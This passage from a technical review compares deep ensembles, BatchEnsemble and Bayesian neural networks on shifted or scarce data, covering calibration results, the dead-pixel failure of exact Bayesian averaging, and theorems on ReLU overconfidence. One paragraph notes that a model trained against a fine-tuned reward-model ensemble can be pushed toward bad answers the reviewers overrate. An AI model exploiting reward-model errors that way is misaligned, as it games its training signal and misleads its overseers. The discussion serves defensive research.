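On the wealth estimates, a Bayesian method was better calibrated than the ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues compared the stated confidence of prediction intervals with the share of true values that fell inside them. All three methods were overconfident, with an average gap of 0.38 for the single network, 0.28 for the ensemble and 0.21 for Rank-1 variational inference. Rank-1 variational inference varies the weights in a restricted way that takes little compute, but it can represent several regions of good weights. Its predictions were about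 as accurate as the ensemble's.

Ensembling sometimes overcorrected for overconfidence. On the animal photographs, a single network with a Laplace approximation was 5 points overconfident, and an ensemble of such networks was 5 points underconfident.

### An ensemble that shares its weights

If the benefit comes from having several different networks, a cheaper method has to keep the differences. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores one full matrix of weights W for each layer and gives member i two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's own matrix is

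Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1 million plus 8,000.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with the real thing on CIFAR-10, training each method five times. These are their results at the highest level of corruption:

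| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble performed like the single network, and its members hardly disagreed. On house numbers, disagreement rose to 0.277 among the deep ensemble's members but stayed at 0.010 among BatchEnsemble's. An engineer who relied on disagreement to detect the change in data would have had a warning from the deep ensemble but almost none from BatchEnsemble.

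Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights that separate networks can reach. The proof is correct but doesn't explain much by itself, because a small set can still be varied, just as a line has no area but can contain points that are far apart. Their second experiment is better evidence. They trained four members on handwritten digits, and the members gave nearly identical answers on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar pictures and had almost the same weights up to scale.

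Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reach the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series. They report that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles with far fewer weights. In one test on California housing data, they kept extreme values of two important features out of the training set. On targets scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the typical error of both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble rose from about 0.1 to 0.18, while the error of a single network and of dropout rose to 0.54.

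The two studies conflict less over how much the members disagree. When the housing data changed, the variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble, so BatchEnsemble's members did separate, but only about a fifth as much. Scale may also matter. Wen and colleagues had reported good results on images with wider and deeper networks and much longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to that. A developer who wants to use BatchEnsemble to save memory should first measure the disagreement on changed data, since calling a method an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its members will disagree.

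### Fine-tuned language models

The members of a full ensemble can also become similar to one another. Developers rarely train a language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a pretrained one, which means training it a little further on the task at hand. For the comments and the product reviews, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, several times and averaged the results.

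The ensemble gained almost nothing. Each comment belongs to groups according to the people it mentions, such as Muslims or LGBTQ people, and the researchers scored each method on the group where it was least accurate:

| Method | Accuracy, worst group | Overconfidence, worst group | Accuracy, all comments | Overconfidence, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | 35 points | 91.6% | 1 point |
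| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 35 points | 91.6% | 1 point |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 18 points | 87.7% | −15 points |
| Variational inference, last layer | 53.7% | 36 points | 91.8% | 6 points |

Across all comments, the ensemble was 92% accurate, and its confidence was within about a point of its accuracy. On its worst group, its accuracy was below 50%, but it was still highly confident. Variational inference raised accuracy on that group by 12 points but left the overconfidence unchanged. SWAG halved the overconfidence by being less confident about all comments, including those it classified well.

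The results on product reviews were similar. Variational inference correctly predicted 69.5% of new reviewers' ratings, compared with 65.9% for the ensemble, but it was overconfident by 15 points, the ensemble by only 6. Dropout was as accurate as the single network and overconfident by only 2 points. The most accurate Bayesian method was the least well calibrated. Which method a developer should prefer depends on whether anyone acts on the confidence estimates.

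The theory of variational inference doesn't predict this accuracy gain, and it remains unexplained. Seligmann and colleagues looked for an ordinary cause. Weaker regularisation made the ordinary network more accurate on the comments, but not as accurate as the variational one. Applying SWAG and dropout to only the last layer, as they had done with variational inference, didn't reproduce the gain on the reviews.

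Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble failed because all its members start from the same pretrained weights and end in the same region of good weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because their animal and building classifiers also started from a single pretrained network, with only a new random last layer for each member, and those ensembles did very well. The language models trained for a similar number of steps, but the steps were smaller, which may have kept the members closer together. Seligmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tried, which is far smaller than today's leading models.

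This matters for reward models, which score another model's answers during training and which developers usually make by fine-tuning a language model. Training pushes the other model towards high-scoring answers, including bad ones that the reward model overrates, so the optimisation creates its own distribution shift. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models can block an error that only some members make. If fine-tuning leaves the members as similar as they were on the comments, they will share most errors, and the ensemble will give little protection. This is an inference from classifiers that Seligmann and colleagues did not test against an optimiser. Optimisation that exploits a model's errors should be a harder test than new reviewers.

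### Predicting quantities from too little data

Many engineering systems predict a number, and their users want an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. Farris and colleagues tested the mildest difficulty, a shortage of training data, with 7,815 titanium dioxide structures. They trained ensembles of ten small networks and three kinds of variational network on all the training data, then on a fifth of it, and kept the test structures the same.

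With all the data, the ensemble's average error was 0.005 electronvolts per atom, and the best Bayesian network's was 0.014. With a fifth of the data, the errors were 0.023 and 0.031, so the ensemble's relative lead shrank. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, two of the Bayesian networks moved slightly ahead of the ensemble (0.075 against 0.082), but the results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

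The uncertainty estimates also gave mixed results when data were scarce. The best-calibrated method was a Bayesian network in which the sizes of the random changes to the weights can vary together. Its calibration error was 0.06, against 0.10 for the ensemble, but its predictions were the least accurate. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were better at identifying its largest errors. Farris and colleagues took the most uncertain quarter of each method's predictions and checked how many were also in the quarter with the largest errors. The share was 59% for the ensemble and at most 52% for the Bayesian networks, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is probably the more useful result for a chemist deciding which structures to recalculate.

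### Leaving the training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets while changing the test conditions in steps. Each method produced intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

In the easiest test, the training and test examples came from the same conditions. The second test created a mild shift along one physical variable, such as temperature. An example with an average temperature had a 50% chance of going into the training data, and one that was a standard deviation hotter had an 18% chance, so the test data were mostly hot but the training data still included some hot examples. In the severe test, the training data had no examples from the range being tested. Models that had learned from concrete up to 28 days old had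 to predict the strength of older concrete, and models of a power plant trained on the coolest three quarters of the hours had to predict its output in the hottest quarter. Two other severe tests introduced a new kind of fault in jet engines and a change of season, from autumn to winter, for an air-quality sensor.

The table shows the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, averaged over the seven datasets. The last column shows the average interval width as a share of the target's range.

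| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |

The neural methods performed equally under familiar conditions. Under severe shift, intervals that should have missed the true value 5% of the time missed it 35% to 46% of the time. The ensemble's intervals contained the true value six percentage points more often than the variational network's, but were about 40% wider. Lawal and colleagues also scored methods by combining interval width with a penalty for missing, and found no systematic difference among the 11 methods that always gave an interval. With only seven datasets, the test could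 easily miss a real difference, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

The kind of shift affected coverage more than the choice of method did. When the test inputs lay beyond the training range, the 11 methods covered 46% of the true values on average. For the new engine fault and the sensor's first winter, they covered 81%. The sensor case is still worrying because its inputs looked similar to the training data. The ensemble covered between 77% and 84% of the readings from December to March, and a check on data from before December had found no problem.

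Lawal and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure to how its networks extrapolate. Beyond its training data, each network's predictions follow a straight line, so the networks disagree only if their lines happen to have different slopes. They did disagree somewhat, and the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger (the median rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings), but the intervals were still far too narrow. An engineer could use them to decide which predictions to check first, but not as safety margins. Widening the intervals might fix them, but Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a scaling factor learned from the training conditions would be large enough.

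The Gaussian process helps show whether a Bayesian method fails because of its prior or because its posterior is only approximate. It is a Bayesian method that puts its prior directly on functions, through a kernel, a formula that sets how similar the outputs should be for nearby inputs. Once the kernel is fixed, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly for small datasets. Using one such dataset, the researchers trained a Gaussian process on simulated buildings whose window area was up to 25% of the floor area, then had it predict the heating needs of buildings with 40%. The 95% intervals contained the true value 8% of the time with the default kernel and 48% of the time with kernels chosen by validation on the training conditions.

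The 8% came from a prior assumption that was wrong for that region, not from an approximation or an error in the computation. On a ship dataset, the same default kernel's intervals covered every test value, but they were twice as wide as the target's whole range. The kernels that scored best in validation lowered the coverage to 80%. The choice of prior made little difference in the film-review test by Izmailov and colleagues, where the inputs were familiar, but it largely determined the result outside the training range, and the training data couldn't show which choice was right. More generally, Lawal and colleagues found that a method's gains from tuning on the training conditions had almost no correlation with its gains under severe shift.

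The networks tested were small and trained on at most 3,000 examples, so larger networks might extrapolate differently. But size alone seems unlikely to help a model predict what happens to concrete after 28 days, because that information has to come from new measurements or from knowledge of the physics.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs and recognising mistakes

Tests such as telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers are relevant to safety only if the method that is best at detecting unfamiliar pictures is also best at detecting where its own predictions are poor.

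Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* by measuring regret, which is how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one. Ordinary datasets have only one label per image, which is too few to measure regret, so the researchers used collections in which many people had labelled every image, including a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels each. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that gives the cat a probability of 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67, which is the lowest possible, so its regret is zero. A network that gives the cat 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.98. The blur accounts for 0.67 of that, and the remaining 0.31 is regret, which comes from what the network hasn't learned.

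They ranked 14 methods, including deep ensembles, SWAG, dropout and a Laplace approximation, by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified high regret, and again by how well it identified pictures from other datasets. On the CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the other datasets were similar and 0.04 when they were very different. The regret ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between repeated runs. On face photographs the two rankings agreed more, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. A method that ranks first on the usual test, identifying unfamiliar pictures, can therefore be mediocre at identifying its own errors.

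The theory predicts this, because a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks inputs by how much more common they are in the new population than in the old one, and that ratio doesn't depend on the network's predictions. For example, a new machine may tint its scans, making them easy to recognise as new even though the network still diagnoses them correctly. The network may also misdiagnose a rare condition in a scan that looks familiar.

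A system that has to limit both its total error and its avoidable error needs two estimates. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best policy is to answer only when

(1 − λ) A + λ E ≤ τ

where A is the aleatoric part of the expected loss, E is the regret, τ is a threshold and λ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the rule depends only on the total risk, and at 1 only on the regret. The rule requires the true values of A and E, so it is useful only if a method can estimate them separately.

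There is evidence that current methods can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) tested nineteen methods and found that their estimates of the two had rank correlations of at least 0.78 on standard benchmarks. They concluded that both estimates measured the same thing. If so, the estimates can't be used to tell whether a better scanner or more training examples would help.

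Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, because networks make more avoidable mistakes on ambiguous images. On the CIFAR-10 images the true correlation was 0.87, so a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate. This is a good objection to the argument of Mucsányi and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the methods work well. On two datasets where the true quantities clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible policy than using the better estimate alone.

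The formula for uncertainty can also change whether an ensemble or a Bayesian network scores better. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes uncertainty in two ways from the same networks' predictions. One treats the predictions as equally likely, as the entropy and variance splits do. The other keeps only the range for each class, so predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither was better on all the measures tested. Comparing an ensemble with a Bayesian network using only one formula is therefore partly a test of that formula.

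### Results side by side

The table compares the deep ensemble with the other methods on changed or scarce data. When one method is the most accurate and another is the best calibrated, the table lists both.

| Study | Data and change | Who won | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seligmann and colleagues | Photographs, heaviest corruption | Ensemble on accuracy; SWAG on calibration | 73% right against 70%; calibration error 0.02 against 0.08 |
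| Seligmann and colleagues | Animals at new locations | Ensemble over SWAG | 75% right against 73%; 2 points overconfident against 12 |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Buildings in later years, worst region | Ensemble over variational inference | 34% right against 31%; 27 points overconfident against 45 |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Wealth from satellite images | Rank-1 variational inference on calibration | Calibration error 0.21 against 0.28 |
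| Seligmann and colleagues | Comments, worst group | Variational inference on accuracy; SWAG on calibration | 54% right against 42%; 18 points overconfident against 35 |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Reviews by new reviewers | Variational inference on accuracy; dropout on calibration | 70% right against 66%; 2 points overconfident against 6 |
| Farris and colleagues | Titanium dioxide, a fifth of the data | Ensemble on average error; a variational network on calibration | 0.023 against 0.031; calibration error 0.06 against 0.10 |
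| Lawal and colleagues | Seven engineering tasks, severe shift | No detectable difference | 95% intervals covered 60% (ensemble), 54% (variational) and 65% (dropout) |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Photographs, heaviest corruption | Ensemble over BatchEnsemble | Calibration error 0.21 against 0.31 |
| Blørstad and colleagues | California housing, extreme values | Ensemble and BatchEnsemble tied, ahead of dropout | Error 0.18 against 0.54 |

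## Whether failures can be foreseen

Neither ensembles nor Bayesian networks did consistently better when the data changed. A principled method could still be the safer choice if people can predict its failures more easily. For example, if two detectors for a self-driving car fail equally often, but engineers know that one of them fails in fog, they can keep a car that uses it off the road in fog.

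People can mean three things when they say that a method fails predictably. They may be able to use the theory to forecast, before deployment, which conditions will make it fail. The system may give a warning during use that an answer is unreliable, for example by lowering its confidence. Or researchers may discover a failure in an experiment and then use the theory to explain and repair it, which is too late for anyone the failure has already affected.

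### Worse than ordinary training on pixelated photographs

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated a failure from the earlier HMC experiments on CIFAR-10. On clean photographs, the Bayesian network sampled with HMC was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution, the single network that ordinary training produces. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, which people can still recognise easily, the Bayesian network got 44% right and the MAP solution 69%.

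The researchers found the same weakness in smaller networks and with other changes. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they brightened the digits or added fog, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks scored almost 20 points below both the ensemble and the MAP solution. The Bayesian networks did comparatively well on digits that the researchers had moved, rotated or stretched.

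Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell to match, because low confidence would warn people that a prediction might be wrong. On average across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the Bayesian networks were better calibrated than the MAP solution. But on the heaviest pixelation and on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, they were worse calibrated and gave the right answers lower log probability, so their confidence was a less reliable warning.

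### Weights that the data never test

The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where the pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If pixel k is always zero, then xₖwₖ is zero whatever the value of wₖ, so the weight has no effect on how well the network fits the training data. Let w₋ₖ stand for all the other weights. If the prior treats wₖ as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

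p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w₋ₖ) p(w₋ₖ) × p(wₖ)

Only the last factor, the prior, contains wₖ. The posterior for this weight is therefore the same as its prior, however much data the network is trained on. This is Lemma 1 in Izmailov and colleagues' paper. Each sample from the exact posterior has a random value for wₖ, whereas the MAP solution takes the value where the prior peaks, which is zero for the usual bell-curve prior.

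The difference has no effect while the pixel stays black. But suppose 100 pixels were black in every training image, and the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in these experiments. If a corruption changes all 100 pixels to 1, the input to each neuron changes by the sum of 100 independent random weights. The variance of this sum is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so each neuron receives noise with a standard deviation of 1. The MAP weights for these pixels are all zero and add no noise.

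In a linear model, averaging over many samples cancels the noise, since it is as often positive as negative. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression such a change leaves the average prediction where it was and only increases the uncertainty, which is how a Bayesian would want a system to respond to something new. Neurons in a deep network usually apply the ReLU function, which prevents this cancellation by replacing negative values with zero. If a neuron's input is normally 0, its output is also 0, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises its average output to about 0.4, because the negative values no longer offset the positive ones. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.

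Dead pixels are an extreme case of a common problem, which arises whenever a linear combination of inputs stays constant in the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior. In a convolutional network, the relevant combinations are those within the small patches that each filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

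Ensembles avoid the problem because their members approximate MAP solutions. Variational inference with an independent bell curve for each weight partly avoids it, since it usually can't represent the exact posterior along these directions. On digits with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, a fully connected network scored 71% with MAP training, 63% with variational inference and 43% with HMC, which comes closest to the exact posterior.

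The ensemble's advantage was accidental, since nobody designed the recipe to handle dead pixels. Regularisation pushes unused weights towards zero, and even without it they stay near their starting values, which are normally small. Izmailov and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way without regularisation were less robust to most corruptions when their starting weights were larger. An engineer who didn't know why the ensemble was robust could remove the protection by changing a default setting, and the score on clean images might not show the loss.

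### Using the explanation

Lemma 1 follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines, so anyone could have derived it before the experiments and forecast the failure. But researchers had not applied the theory to the right question. They found the problem through experiments and used theory to explain it afterwards. As far as Izmailov and colleagues knew, nobody had explained the failure before them, and they give several reasons for finding it surprising.

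Researchers can use an explanation of one failure to forecast others. Without any labels, an engineer can calculate how much the training inputs vary in each direction and list the directions in which they barely vary. Corruptions that add variation in those directions should do the most harm. This fits the results for noise and for moved or rotated digits, although the researchers already knew those results. The experiments with very little data are a better test, because a small training set leaves more directions without variation. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53% and the MAP solution 66%. With 100 they scored 65% and 74%, and with 1,000 both scored 90%.

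The explanation also led to a repair. Izmailov and colleagues replaced the prior for the first layer with a bell curve whose covariance is

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. If ε is 0.0001, the 100 lit pixels add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

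On CIFAR-10, the version with the new prior was the only Bayesian one that consistently matched the deep ensemble in both calibration and log probability, so the prior also made the network's confidence a better warning of errors. Researchers had tried priors of several other shapes, and none closed the gap with the MAP solution on MNIST. But the new prior helped only with failures that have the cause it was designed for. In the convolutional digit network, it raised accuracy from 33% to 58% under Gaussian noise and from 91% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It made little difference under brightness and fog, which raise the image's average value. A filter responds to such a change in proportion to the sum of its weights, so the researchers designed another prior that keeps this sum near zero. That prior helped with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise.

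Neither repair deals with a misleading pattern in the training data. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. A fully connected Bayesian network scored 91% with the usual prior and 87% with the new one. The added pixels varied a lot in training, so the new prior allowed them larger weights.

Putting almost no weight on the dead pixels may also have a drawback. When they light up, the network will give nearly the same answer with the same confidence. That is good if the cause is harmless noise, but if the pixels light up because the scanner is broken, the network's output won't reflect that warning sign.

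### Confidence far from the training data

Theory has done better at predicting confidence on inputs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network built from ReLU and linear layers gives nearly 100% confidence on such inputs. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number t, it eventually enters a region and stays there. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to t, so the confidence approaches 100%.

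The proof assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have scores with the same slope in that region, and the result holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues also note that the usual remedies don't help. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, just makes the network become certain farther out. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't catch these answers, because their confidence is high.

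The theorem explains why some networks were confident about meaningless images, which other researchers had already reported. Because it covers every network of this type, it also predicts the same failure in networks that nobody has built yet. In an ensemble, each member becomes certain of some class, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that choose the most popular one. If four out of five agree, it approaches 80%, and if all five agree, it approaches 100%.

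Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Bayesian treatment limits this confidence when there are two classes. Putting a bell-curve distribution on the last layer's weights is enough; the rest of the network can stay unchanged. The score for a given input then also has a bell-curve distribution, with mean m and variance v. The network turns a score a into a probability with the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the Bayesian prediction is the average of σ(a) over the distribution of scores.

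This average has no exact formula, but the logistic curve has almost the same shape as the probit function Φ, which gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below a given value:

σ(a) ≈ Φ(a√(π/8))

The average of Φ over a bell curve does have an exact formula. Using it and then converting back gives

average of σ(a) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data, the last layer's inputs grow in proportion to t, so m grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t². Suppose that m = 2t and v = t². The expression inside σ is then 2t / √(1 + πt²/8). For large t the 1 under the root becomes negligible and t cancels, leaving 2 / √(π/8) = 3.19. The confidence therefore levels off at σ(3.19), or 96%:

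| Distance t | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 95.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 96% |

The approximation slightly understates the limit. Far enough away, each setting of the weights gives one class a probability of nearly 1, so the exact limit is the share of settings that predict the more common class. That share is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive, or 97.7%. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble both average predictions across settings, but the Bayesian layer uses all the settings in its distribution instead of five.

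The theorem gives an upper limit for every direction at once:

confidence far away ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average last-layer weights, and λ is the smallest variance of the distribution in any direction. An engineer can calculate both after training and before deployment, so this is a forecast, but it may be useless. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the upper limit is practically 100%. Even the 96% in the example is a poor warning, because a driver who takes over only when confidence drops below 95% would never take over at large distances.

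A larger prior variance lowers confidence far away but also lowers it on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by asking for high confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on random noise. They then tested the networks on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100 for two classes and by 2,000 for ten:

| Training data | Ordinary network, confidence on noise | Bayesian last layer, confidence on noise | Lowest possible |
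|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 98.9% | 50.6% | 50% |
| Two MNIST digits | 100% | 67.5% | 50% |
| All ten CIFAR-10 classes | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10% |
| All ten MNIST digits | 100% | 99.9% | 10% |

The results for two classes agree with the theorem, although tuning on noise probably made them look better than they would on other strange inputs. One drawback was that average confidence on familiar pictures from the two CIFAR-10 classes fell from 96% to 76%. Accuracy did not change, because this approximation does not move the boundary between the two classes.

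The theorem covers only two-class problems. Kristiadi and colleagues took their results as a sign that the theory carries over to more classes, but the network trained on all ten digits was still 99.9% confident. A Laplace approximation over every layer reduced its confidence to 56%. Someone who relied on the two-class proof for a ten-class system could have got no protection.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains why the limit can be so high. The mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. The paper proposes adding a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. If the process adds 0.1t³ to the variance in the example, confidence falls to 90% at t = 10, 72% at t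 = 100 and 58% at t = 1,000, and continues towards 50%. Engineers can add the process to a trained Bayesian network without retraining, and the proof covers any number of classes.

These theorems are about what happens as the distance from the training data grows without limit. Hein and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The pixelated photographs and the concrete older than 28 days were not extremely far from the training data either. The guarantees are more relevant to a sensor whose readings have no natural upper limit, such as one that can report an absurdly high pressure when it breaks.

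The pixelation failure and the limit on confidence both arise because the posterior keeps a lot of uncertainty about weights that the data barely constrain. In the last layer, this uncertainty lowers confidence without changing the chosen class, but in the first layer it passes through the rest of the network and changes the answer. This is an argument for treating only the last layer as Bayesian, which also takes much less computation, though one can then no longer claim to average over the whole posterior.

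### Predicting an ensemble's accuracy from its ordinary score

Nobody derived the deep ensemble from assumptions that would show when it fails, but people can also forecast failures from past results. Researchers had found that a network's accuracy on a standard test often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Plotted against each other for many networks, the two accuracies fell close to a line. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether ensembles do better on shifted data than this line predicts.

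They used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and built ensembles of four. The shifted data included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs of the same classes from another source, and corrupted images. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and separate lines fitted to the two groups differed by at most 1%. Suppose single networks with ordinary accuracies of 90% and 94% score 70% and 78% on a shifted test. An ensemble or a larger single network with an ordinary accuracy of 96% should then score about 82%.

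Ensembles therefore do improve accuracy on shifted data, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary data would lead one to expect. The same was true of log loss and the Brier score, and mixing architectures in one ensemble did not change the result. Expected calibration error was an exception, because its value on ordinary data was a poor predictor of its value on shifted data. An engineer could forecast how often the system would be wrong on shifted data, but not how poorly calibrated its confidence would be by this measure.

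Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members is a sign of unfamiliar data. The members did disagree more on shifted data, but each member also became less sure by itself, and inputs that make single networks unsure tend to make them disagree. The researchers therefore compared familiar and shifted pictures on which the members were equally unsure on average. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it should have been higher on the shifted pictures. It was almost the same, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or too small to distinguish from chance.

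By contrast, Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference gives more varied predictions on shifted data after a similar adjustment. This supports the theory, but nobody can do exact inference in a large network. The ensemble experiment also used only shifted pictures from classes the networks had learned, so disagreement may still add information when an input belongs to none of them. For shifts within known classes, an engineer who already monitors the uncertainty of one good network probably gains little extra warning from monitoring disagreement among several.

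### When the line breaks

The HMC network's failure on pixelated photographs is one exception to the line, and Izmailov and colleagues found their result surprising partly because of the usual relation. The line is based on how networks trained in the ordinary way have behaved, so it need not hold for a network trained by another method.

It can also break for ordinary networks that rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mostly for its sickest patients, a network can improve its score by learning to recognise the machine. Relying more on the machine improves the network's score at that hospital but lowers it at one that uses portable machines for everybody.

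*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations bend the line into a moon shape. They also weaken a method that Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022 for predicting accuracy without new labels. The method measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer on the new data, because agreement usually follows the same line as accuracy. With a spurious correlation, agreement was higher than accuracy. Networks that have learned the same false cue make the same mistakes, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

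Agreement can work well on other shifts, even when the theory behind it does not apply. The original derivation assumes calibrated networks, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested the method on two shifted datasets where that assumption failed. The ranking by agreement correlated with the ranking by true accuracy at 0.98 on microscope images of cells and 0.93 on a shifted version of ImageNet. Calibration was much worse on the cell images, where the ranking was better. This is good evidence for using agreement to choose between models, but a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is accurate enough to be safe.

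An average can also hide groups of examples on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted datasets for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. Some contained more than half of the shifted examples. A search like this will turn up some groups by chance, but the size of these groups and the recognisable features their members share make chance a less likely explanation. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives a medical example from this research. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there looked good.

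*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears on many benchmarks because they don't include the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are meant to test. If so, an engineer can use the line to forecast accuracy under shifts like those in the benchmarks, but not to foresee a shift that makes a useful cue misleading.

Theory can help predict when that will happen. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a reversal on digits whose colour usually matched their label in training, so that networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy after the shift. This happened when some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them exactly. The usual relation returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones. The paper also proves that, in a simple linear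 setting, conditions of this kind are together enough to cause the reversal. Before sending its network to another site, a hospital could audit its labels and check whether the network has memorised the wrong ones. It would still have to find out which cues will change at the new site, which it can't learn from its own test scores.

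## Privacy and adversarial examples: proofs against an opponent who adapts

Attackers search for inputs that make a network fail, whereas fog, a new hospital or an unusually cold winter can make it fail without anyone intending it. If a network misreads one road sign in a million, most drivers will never meet that sign, but an attacker can find it and put it up beside a road. An average score on a random test sample is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers, and a proof that covers every case within its limits ought to be worth more. Researchers have been able to check this in data privacy and adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer), two fields where people use both proofs and heuristics.

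### What differential privacy guarantees

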